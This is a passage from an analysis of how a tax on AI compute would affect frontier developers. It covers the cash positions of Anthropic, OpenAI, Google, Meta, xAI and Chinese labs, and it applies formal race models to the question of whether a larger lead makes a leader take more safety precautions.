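Outsiders can't directly observe whether a developer would spend an extra dollar on compute, but they can look for signs of it.

Losses are a weak sign that a developer is short of cash, because a company can choose to lose money for years while investors pay for its growth. The terms on which it raises money are more informative. A company that asks for $30 billion and gets $15 billion is probably close to the limit of what it can raise, and so is one that pays lenders a much higher rate than its rivals. The best evidence would be a developer turning down available compute because it couldn't pay, but developers seldom announce this. A large stock of unspent cash suggests that money isn't limiting a developer's spending, unless it has already promised the cash to suppliers.

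Developers that are short of chips or electricity can look short of cash, because in both cases they say they need more compute. The difference is whether more money would help. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that Anthropic lists a failure to secure enough compute among its major risks. But Anthropic had plenty of cash, so money was probably not the obstacle.

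A rich buyer can sometimes get compute during a shortage by outbidding someone else. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one whole data centre and part of another, a price Epoch AI thinks may be well above the usual one. By May, chip rents had risen about 30 per cent this year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause.

The tax forces a developer to buy less compute if it is short of cash, but not if it is short only of chips.

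### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic's IPO in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If it has spent little since June, it now has around $210 billion.

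Anthropic has also signed compute contracts that Muppidi and Hirsch put at up to $807 billion, about four times its cash, so most of the money will have to come from future revenue or new investors. Some are flexible. From 2027, for instance, Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, at 90 days' notice. But many others require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the compute, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

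Anthropic isn't short of cash now, but it could be in a few years. Understanding AI warns that the company could struggle to pay if its revenue growth keeps slowing. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then rose by 45 per cent in the third.

OpenAI's position is weaker, and it is harder to check because its recent figures come mostly from documents that newspapers have seen, whereas Anthropic's come from a public filing. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. The real gap is probably wider, because OpenAI's figure is adjusted and companies usually leave some costs out of adjusted figures. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic made an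 adjusted profit of 11 per cent of revenue.

OpenAI expects to need much more money. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* describes a presentation, seen by the Financial Times, in which the company forecasts spending about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. It expects revenue of $840 billion over the same period, which would not cover even that spending. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* lists another $262 billion of spending, which brings the shortfall to $278 billion. On these forecasts, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March runs out by 2028.

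In November, OpenAI reportedly asked investors for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and got $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* relays this from a CNBC report and names no source inside the deal. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up about 12 per cent more of its shares per dollar than it had hoped. This is the best public sign that a leading developer is near the limit of its budget, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have refused more money at a still lower valuation.

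However, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its compute target by more than 40 per cent between February and July. The forecast shortfall fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion. OpenAI would be unlikely to raise its target that much if it were giving up compute for lack of money. But it may not buy all the compute it targets, and the target depends on annual revenue growing almost tenfold by 2030. OpenAI also set the target before the disappointing round in November.

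### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising and their other businesses, but both have turned to investors this year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI building programme. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the companies need outside money because spending on data centres and chips now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

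A company that can raise $80 billion on good terms isn't cash-constrained, but the terms are getting worse. The Arizona Daily Star describes higher borrowing costs and a worldwide sell-off in technology shares, as investors doubt that data centres will pay for themselves quickly. If Meta raised much less than it wanted, its position would look more like OpenAI's.

Google's and Meta's AI laboratories have less compute than the size of the companies suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 4 million Nvidia H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, but that its laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly under half of that compute. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million and may have used half for frontier AI. OpenAI rented about 1.7 million and Anthropic at least 1 million. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, and all of the companies have expanded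 since.

xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its own listing in June, as Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports. It has also agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, which spreads the cost over several years.

xAI's deal with Anthropic suggests that compute isn't its main problem. It is renting out a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, close to half of what it had at the end of last year. A developer that would spend an extra dollar on compute wouldn't normally do this, unless the rent was high enough to pay for more compute elsewhere. That is possible, since xAI plans to expand its second data centre to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI also thinks that two of its earlier models, Grok 3 and Grok 4, were probably inefficient for their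 size.

### Smaller and Chinese developers

Chinese developers have far less compute than the American leaders, but this doesn't mean they are short of cash. Epoch AI attributes the gap to American export controls and China's weaker chip industry, and expects it to last at least two or three years.

A Chinese laggard that was short of chips but not cash would pay a Chinese compute tax without cutting its compute. But Chinese developers can spend money to get more chips, either by smuggling them or by renting them through cloud companies. A developer that could rent more abroad if it had the funds is cash-constrained, even if export controls are what make its compute so expensive.

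Mistral, a French developer, is a more likely example of a laggard short of cash. Epoch AI counts it among the developers with relatively little compute, and export controls aimed at China can't explain that. Less is public about Mistral's and DeepSeek's funding than about that of the largest developers, and either could have investors willing to pay for more compute than it now uses.

The capability column in the table below is rough. In May, Epoch AI put Google behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, where a model writes software with little supervision, and described Meta as trying to catch up. The order of the top two is unsettled. Axios put Anthropic ahead in June, largely because of its business customers, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

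| Developer | Capability | Compute at end of 2025, in H100s | Main sources of money | Short of cash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Top two | At least 1 million | Investors and its own sales | Not now |
| OpenAI | Top two | About 1.7 million | Investors and its own sales | Possibly |
| Google DeepMind | Close behind | Slightly under 2 million | Google's other businesses | Probably not |
| Meta | Catching up | Perhaps 1 million | Advertising and a planned share sale | Probably not |
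| xAI | Behind | 0.6 to 0.7 million | SpaceX and rent from Anthropic | Probably not |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Behind | Under a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 spending | Unclear | Short of chips, perhaps cash too |
| DeepSeek | Behind | Unclear | Unclear | Short of chips, perhaps cash too |
| Mistral | Behind | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly |

### When the leader is the one short of cash

OpenAI and Meta may be an example of a constrained leader and a richer laggard. Suppose the leader in the running example has a total budget of 16, which buys 16 units of compute before the tax, and would buy more if it could. The laggard has plenty of money and buys 4 units. After the 25 per cent tax, the leader can afford only 12.8 units. If the laggard pays the tax and keeps its 4 units, the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's falls from 4 to 3.2. With a 10 per cent tax, it falls to about 3.6.

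The laggard might not keep all 4 units, though. The leader's elasticity is now 1 because its budget is fixed, so the new ratio is 4 × 1.25^(e − 1), where e is the laggard's elasticity.

| Laggard's elasticity | Leader's compute | Laggard's compute | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

A rich laggard that buys compute mainly to earn revenue could be in the bottom row, and then the tax would widen the leader's margin even though the leader is short of cash. In the benchmark contest, the laggard is in the third row and the ratio stays at 4. But if winning is worth 25 to the laggard, it loses very little by ignoring the tax and keeping all 4 units, because its expected profit is 0.95, compared with 1 if it cuts back to 3.2.

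Google and Meta probably belong nearer the top of the table. Epoch AI notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has promised his AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and he could keep that promise by taking chips from other parts of the company. Google could similarly protect DeepMind's share by letting its cloud business or older products grow more slowly, but it would lose some cloud revenue and so would not want to do this indefinitely.

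The same percentages apply whatever the starting ratio. If Meta's laboratory used half of Meta's chips at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as the laboratory. A 25 per cent tax that cut OpenAI's purchases by a fifth and did not change Meta's would eventually lower the ratio to about 1.2. OpenAI may already have had slightly less compute than Google, and the tax would put it further behind. OpenAI could still have the better models, because a lead in capability doesn't require a lead in compute.

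The tax could also widen one gap while narrowing another. If Anthropic had already planned its purchases and could easily pay, it would keep buying while OpenAI cut back. OpenAI's compute would then fall relative to both Anthropic's and Meta's.

### Would investors cover the tax?

A leader with a fixed budget might ask its investors for the extra money. In the example, it needs another 4 to keep its 16 units after the tax. If investors provide half of that, it can buy 14.4 units, 3.6 times as many as a laggard that keeps 4. If they provide all of it, the ratio stays at 4, as it would if the leader had no budget limit.

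Anthropic's investors would almost certainly have provided the money this November. Buyers ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50 the next day. Anthropic's new shares would have raised about $27 billion more at the opening price, although it might not have found buyers for all of them.

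OpenAI's investors seem less generous, since they reportedly provided only half of what it asked for. But a tax would add little to what they already fund. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A 10 per cent tax on that would be $5 billion, which OpenAI could raise by selling about 0.4 per cent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who expect OpenAI to win a large share of the AI market wouldn't abandon it over 0.4 per cent a year, unless they took the tax as a sign of harsher measures to come.

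Some investors have a further reason to help because they also sell compute. Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI and agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion, while Anthropic has committed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. If a tax made Anthropic cut its future orders, Amazon would lose sales. Google is a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers, but Google's own lab, DeepMind, would gain if Anthropic had to cut back. A small developer without a chip maker or cloud company among its backers would have to persuade investors who gain from its compute spending only if the developer succeeds.

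Investors may also become less willing to pay. One fund manager quoted by Moran thinks the market is moving past an early phase of "investment in compute at any cost". Raising money for a tax may be harder than raising it for chips, because paying the tax gives a developer nothing extra to show investors. If borrowing costs keep rising, a developer whose investors would cover the tax today could be on a fixed budget in a year or two.

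### What a 10 per cent tax would cost

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have recent figures good enough for an estimate. The amounts below are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because they assume that developers pay the whole tax and don't cut their purchases.

A 10 per cent tax on Anthropic's $8.95 billion of compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have been about $0.9 billion ($1.8 billion at an annual rate). It would have taken a little under a quarter of the company's cash flow for those six months, which Mowshowitz puts at $3.9 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest over the same period, enough to cover the tax.

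The tax looks larger relative to Anthropic's profit. In the second quarter, Anthropic brought in about $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, which implies that it spent about $5.6 billion on compute. The tax on that spending would have taken more than half of its operating profit of nearly $1 billion.

OpenAI's $5 billion tax bill for 2026 would equal a third of the money it reportedly raised in November. Over its five-year plan, the tax would total about $86 billion and raise the forecast shortfall from $278 billion to about $364 billion. The tax would take about as much as OpenAI would lose if its revenue over the same period came in 10 per cent below forecast. If OpenAI couldn't raise the extra money and paid the whole tax out of its compute budget, it could buy about 9 per cent less compute than planned.

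Zhipu is the only smaller developer with usable figures, and they are more than a year old. It spent 1.145 billion yuan on computing for research in the first half of 2025. A Chinese tax of 10 per cent on that spending would have been about 115 million yuan, which would have added about 4.5 per cent to its total costs when it was already losing money. The same rate would have added about 5 per cent to Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic could have paid the tax from its cash.

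The estimates for the two American companies depend heavily on what the tax covers. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic's compute costs include cloud fees, rented data-centre space, leased equipment and energy. A tax on chips or electricity alone would apply to only some of these costs.

The bills would also grow quickly. If Anthropic spread its $807 billion of contracts evenly over ten years, it would spend about $80 billion a year and owe $8 billion in tax, more than four times what it would owe at this year's rate of spending. Its ability to pay that as easily depends mainly on whether its revenue grows as fast as it assumed when it signed the contracts.

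## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

A larger lead can make the leader more careful if the leader uses it for precautions and doesn't value being ahead for its own sake. In the best-known model of AI races, a leader that knows its lead takes exactly as much care as the lead allows. With illustrative numbers, a tax that raises the compute ratio from 4 to 5 would cut the chance of disaster in that model from 40 to 30 per cent. But a model from September 2026 can give the opposite result, because a leader that is far ahead has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. Developers' conduct in 2026 doesn't fit either model neatly.

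### How a lead pays for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with 0. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is "enmity", how much a team minds a rival winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives an example in which an enmity of 0.4 means that a team regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

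Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning that way is therefore just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake when

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

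The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety level s to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or to 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.30, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.60. The rival could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.30, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.30. Letting the leader win gives it 0.60 × 0.5, also 0.30, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.70 instead, the rival could overtake with a safety level of 0.40 and expect a payoff of 0.40, more than the 0.35 it expects from losing.

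This race ends when somebody wins. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They expect a larger lead to have a similar effect there, giving the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. They also point out that being first isn't always an advantage, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the pioneer's research. If coming second is only slightly worse than winning, e is small, and even a narrow lead is enough for full safety.

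### From a compute ratio to months

Δ is measured in units of safety, so applying the model to a compute tax takes two more assumptions.

One is that frontier compute grows fourfold a year, the rate that Gan also assumes. A laggard with a quarter of the leader's compute then has what the leader had a year ago, so a ratio of 4 is a lead of 12 months. In general,

lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln 4

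where ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 5, which results if the leader keeps its planned cluster after the tax, is a lead of about 13.9 months. A ratio of 3.2, which results if the leader buys compute for revenue, is a lead of about 10.1 months.

The other assumption is that a 12-month lead equals a Δ of 0.30, which means that going from no precautions to complete safety would set a developer back 40 months. The length of that delay depends on the safety-performance tradeoff, which is how much harder or more expensive it becomes to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. The 40-month figure is invented, so the table also gives results for a much longer and a much shorter delay. Enmity is 0.5 throughout.

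| Compute ratio | Lead in months | Safety if full precautions cost 120 months | Safety if they cost 40 months | Safety if they cost 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10.1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 1 |

At 40 months, each month of lead adds 5 percentage points to the chance of avoiding disaster, and the tax can raise or lower that chance by about 10 points. The tax matters most when precautions take a long time but a leader with a year's lead can still complete a good part of them. If they take much longer than that, the leader is reckless with or without the tax, and if they take little time, it can complete them all anyway.

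A 25 per cent rise in the compute ratio adds 1.9 months to a lead of any length, and a 20 per cent fall removes 1.9 months. OpenAI's estimated compute ratio of about 1.5 over Meta's AI laboratory would correspond to a lead of 3.5 months. If the tax lowered that ratio to 1.2, the lead would shrink to 1.6 months, less than half its original length. The same tax would shorten a 12-month lead by only about a sixth.

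The tax's effect on the lead also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's stock did in 2025, the tax would move the lead by 2.4 months instead of 1.9.

In the benchmark contest, where the ratio stays at 4, the tax delays both developers by 1.9 months in reaching any given amount of compute. The lead is still 12 months, so safety is still 0.60.

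A 12-month lead in compute also gives a lead of less than 12 months in capability. Gan gives a formula for how long a developer takes to get through the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If two developers begin this period level and one has a quarter of the other's compute, it finishes about 8.6 months later under this formula. The gap is less than 12 months because the laggard keeps making progress during the year that its compute takes to reach the leader's starting level. If the tax changes the compute ratio from 4 to 5 or 3.2, the gap becomes 10.2 or 7.1 months. On the 40-month scale, the leader's safety would be 0.43 before the tax, and 0.51 or 0.36 after it. The tax still changes safety by 0.07 or 0.08, but from a lower starting level.

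Enmity can matter as much as the lead. Bova and colleagues study an agreement under which the winner gives away part of its profits, so that developers have less to compete for. If the winner gave away a quarter, and developers regarded the money going to good causes as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.39 by Bova and colleagues' formula. The leader's safety would rise from 0.60 to 0.76 without any change in its lead. This increase in safety is larger than the one the tax produces when the leader keeps its whole cluster.

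### A leader with more to lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gains no more from winning by a large margin than by a small one, so it uses its whole lead to take precautions. A real developer that is further ahead can charge more and win more customers, so it may prefer to keep its lead.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a full stop to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

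For firms that start even, the outcome depends on how dangerous it is to develop faster than safety research advances. If the danger is low, they race, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps them permanently at the pace of safety research. If the danger is high, moving at that pace is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. In between, either can happen, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a unit of development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, while safety advances at half of full speed. Either outcome is then possible at hazard rates between 0.5 and 1.

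When one firm is ahead, the laggard races until it catches up. The leader slows down only if safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise, waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth, so the leader keeps racing to preserve its lead despite the danger. A leader that slows down gives up its lead because it waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does.

In the paper's example with a hazard rate of 0.9, the leader is just level with safety and 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival. Per unit of the leader's current profit, slowing down is worth about 0.370 and racing forever is worth 0.345. The paper's formulas imply that with a lead of 0.5 units, slowing down would be worth only 0.337, while racing would still be worth 0.345. The two options are worth the same at a lead of about 0.29, where the leader's profit is about a third higher than it would be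 against an equally capable rival. Beyond that point, the leader does better to race forever than to slow down at once, so a tax that widened its lead could make it less careful.

The reason is that the leader benefits from slowing down only once the rival has caught up and agrees to move slowly too. With a large lead, the leader has to wait a long time for this while its rival reduces its profits. Fudenberg and Koh similarly explain that the laggard races because the leader would be less willing to wait if the laggard fell further behind. The result holds only in the middle range of danger. In this example, if the hazard rate is above 1, slowing down at once is better than racing forever, whatever the size of the lead.

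Some examples in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, suggest the opposite. In that paper's model, the firms start level, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped. The more advanced firm always gets at least as far as a firm would choose to go if its rival never left the starting line. It never goes past a limit set by how much a firm gains from pulling ahead of a level rival.

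These limits can be far apart. In one example, the firms' market shares depend on the capability gap between them. With one set of values from the paper's charts, a firm with no effective rival stops after about 1.9 units of development, while two equally capable firms may go on to about 3.5. A firm that already has most of the market gains little by pulling further ahead, so it stops sooner. In another example, each advance raises a firm's profit by the same percentage wherever its rival is, so the two limits are equal. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* uses this second profit formula.

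Whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful depends partly on how much it would gain by extending that lead. A leader that is mostly trying to take customers from a close rival can slow down once it is well ahead. But a larger lead gives it no reason to be more careful if each advance keeps raising its profits by the same percentage, or if slowing down would mean losing the lead altogether. A developer that expects AI to speed up its own research may well be in one of these last two situations.

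### What identical laboratories leave out

Gan models a race between three identical laboratories, so none has a lead, but the model illustrates how much speed competition might add. The laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months when they race. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much compute each may use for research, chosen to maximise their joint profits. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and 6 per cent under the rule. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs rather than findings, and Gan takes them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

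The laboratories in Gan's model race because each bears only part of the danger it creates and because arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize. They are identical and all arrive together, so the comparison of 18 with 69 months can't show whether a laboratory with a 14-month lead would behave differently from one with a 12-month lead. Gan names observable leads and unequal laboratories among the things that could change the results.

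Gan's formula for the prize allows a rough calculation. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. Gan also calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. The figure is 8.3 per cent for level laboratories in the race. The same formula gives about 7.0 per cent for a laboratory that will still arrive a year early, and about 6.7 per cent for one that will arrive 13.9 months early. The figure under the common rule is 0.25 per cent.

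In Gan's results, a figure of about 7 per cent corresponds to a laboratory that puts roughly a quarter of its compute into research instead of half. A year's lead would therefore slow the leader noticeably. The extra 1.9 months from the tax would slow it only slightly, and neither would bring it close to the pace of the common rule.

A leader might also use part of a larger lead to go faster. Gan doesn't model this directly, but when safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories in his model respond to the lower danger by racing faster. This cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain in most of the cases he reports. If a leader responded to a larger lead in the same way, the 10-point gain in the earlier table would shrink to about 7 points.

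The leader's caution also reduces the risk of disaster less in Gan's model than in Armstrong's, because any laboratory can cause a disaster in Gan's model, whereas only the winner can in Armstrong's. If one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three.

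### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 policy on when to hold back development ties pausing to having a significant lead over competitors. This resembles Armstrong's formula, in which a leader takes no precautions when its lead is zero. But a company may write such a condition mainly to keep its options open, and it could still pause without a lead if it saw something alarming enough.

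Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training in 2026, while they were close rivals. Any lead either had was short, so the formula would have predicted very little caution from them. Because the pauses covered only part of their work, the companies may have lost little ground. But they still gave up some speed when, according to the model, doing so would hurt them most.

Askell and colleagues suggest why a developer might be careful even without a lead. Unsafe products can drive away customers, damage a company's reputation, and bring lawsuits or stricter regulation. Many employees also care about the effects of what they build. Askell and colleagues doubt that these pressures are strong enough, but none of them disappears when a rival gets closer, so they would keep the leader's safety from falling below some minimum. If that minimum were 0.55, a tax that shortened the lead from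 12 to 10.1 months would reduce safety from 0.60 to 0.55, not to 0.50.

The heads of these companies tend to talk about what their rivals will do rather than how far behind those rivals are. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a pause would be very hard to enforce. In September, Amodei called for slower development, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes a similar situation in its middle range, where firms will slow down if they expect their rivals to do the same. A larger lead does little to make firms expect this.

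A laboratory experiment with human players supports part of Armstrong's result. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants saw their position in the race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But this result compares players who were behind with those who were not, so it doesn't show whether a larger lead makes players more careful.

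### Leaders that don't know their lead

Armstrong's formula holds only when the teams know each other's capabilities. The paper also covers two cases where they don't. If no team knows even its own capability, every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. A larger μ means capability matters more relative to cutting corners. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Neither formula includes the actual lead, so a tax that widened the lead without anyone noticing would not change the leader's behaviour.

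Knowing the size of the lead doesn't necessarily improve safety overall. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.6, the winner's safety is 0.60 when neither team knows any capabilities. It averages about 0.27 when each team knows only its own capability, and about 0.40 when both teams know both capabilities. Teams that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners, and this outweighs the extra care a leader takes when it knows its lead is large.

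AI developers are probably somewhere between these cases, because they can test each other's released models but not unreleased ones. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm hide its progress for a fixed time before release. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger secret lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder for both to keep to a slow pace. A developer that appears to be 12 months ahead may therefore act as if it were only 6 months ahead, in case its rival has something unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reduce the delay. They view openness more favourably than Armstrong and colleagues do because their firms can react to what they learn, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once.

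### Which rival counts?

In Armstrong's model, Δ is the distance between the leader and the second-ranked team, so a tax that slows only lower-ranked developers doesn't change Δ. If the developer short of cash is a smaller company such as Mistral, and not one of the top two, a tax could cut its compute by a fifth and leave the leader's untouched without making the leader more careful, because the leader's nearest rival would be as close as before.

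A close rival that doesn't pay the tax is a more serious problem. Suppose a foreign developer also has 4 units of compute and its government doesn't tax them. The table uses the leader's purchases from the earlier examples and the 40-month scale.

| What the leader does after the tax | Leader's compute | Safety if the only rival pays the tax | Safety with an untaxed rival at 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
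| Keeps its planned cluster | 16 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Follows the benchmark contest | 12.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Buys compute for revenue | 10.2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

With the untaxed foreign developer in the race, the tax can no longer raise the leader's safety above its initial 0.60, because the leader's advantage either stays the same or shrinks. If the tax also lowered chip prices abroad, the foreign developer could buy more than 4 units, and the leader's safety would fall further.

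## What does the tax do to the laggard's caution and to total risk?

The tax can make a laggard more or less careful. It leaves the laggard with less compute for everything, including safety. It may also push the laggard further behind, and the laggard could respond by cutting corners or giving up. The effect on total risk depends on whether a developer that loses the race can still cause a disaster. A reckless laggard does limited harm if only the winner can cause one, because the laggard seldom wins. But if any developer can, the laggard's recklessness may outweigh the leader's extra care.

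### Splitting compute between performance and safety

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer divides the compute it buys between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. If X_p and X_s are the two amounts, then

performance = B × X_p^β

odds of safety = A × X_s^α / performance^θ

Odds of 4 mean a developer is four times as likely to avoid a disaster as to cause one, so its chance of avoiding one is 80 per cent. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the compute for safety raises the odds by about 41 per cent.

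The parameter θ measures the tradeoff between safety and performance. At θ = 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. θ can also be negative, if making a system more capable makes it safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars might have a low or negative θ, because customers are unlikely to buy one that isn't both capable and safe.

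A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets the prize if no disaster occurs, and a disaster may harm every developer beyond the loss of the prize.

### When everyone has less compute

Suppose a tax leaves two identical developers with 20 per cent less compute each, and neither changes how it splits compute between safety and performance. Less compute for safety lowers the odds of avoiding disaster. But performance also falls, and a less capable system may be easier to make safe. The two effects multiply the odds by 0.8^(α − θβ), so the odds rise only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers are free to choose how much compute to buy and how to split it.

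The table assumes that α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1, and that each developer's odds were 4 before the tax.

| θ | Odds of safety after the tax | Chance that one developer avoids disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Developers would probably change how they split compute between safety and performance, which would make the effect smaller. As a system gets safer, further precautions achieve less, so the developer moves some compute back to performance. If developers lose only the prize in a disaster, the model's formulas give odds of avoiding disaster of 3.67 at θ = 0, compared with 3.58 under a fixed split, and 4.11 at θ = 2, compared with 4.47. At θ = 2, a tax that removes a fifth of the industry's compute raises each developer's chance of avoiding disaster by less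 than half a percentage point.

There is little evidence on whether θ is above or below the dividing line for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. They offer this as a case where cheaper compute might improve safety. But the models in that study were far less capable than today's, and teaching a chatbot to avoid harmful answers may be much easier than controlling a system that can do research on its own.

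### When the tax helps one developer more

If the leader keeps buying as much compute as before and the laggard buys less, the tax changes their relative positions much as a subsidy to the leader would. Jensen and colleagues study such subsidies by letting developers pay different prices for compute.

A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided that developers would lose more from a disaster than they would gain from winning. Rivals can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This result also assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake would put some of the extra compute into performance.

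A smaller subsidy can do harm. In his summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen warns that safety can be "especially bad" when one developer has only a small advantage, because laggards may then trade safety for performance to catch up. The tax in the running example raises the compute ratio from 4 to 5 at most, a factor of 1.25. If two developers started level, the same proportional increase would give one of them an advantage that is far from overwhelming, which could put them in the dangerous range.

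Jensen and colleagues also compare subsidizing the leader with subsidizing the laggard. In their illustration, the leader gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and whichever developer receives the subsidy pays half price. If either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the laggard when θ is low, because both developers are then willing to spend on safety and helping the leader mainly makes the laggard cut corners. It is better to subsidize the leader when θ is high, because both are then reluctant to spend on safety and it helps more to reduce competitive pressure on the leader.

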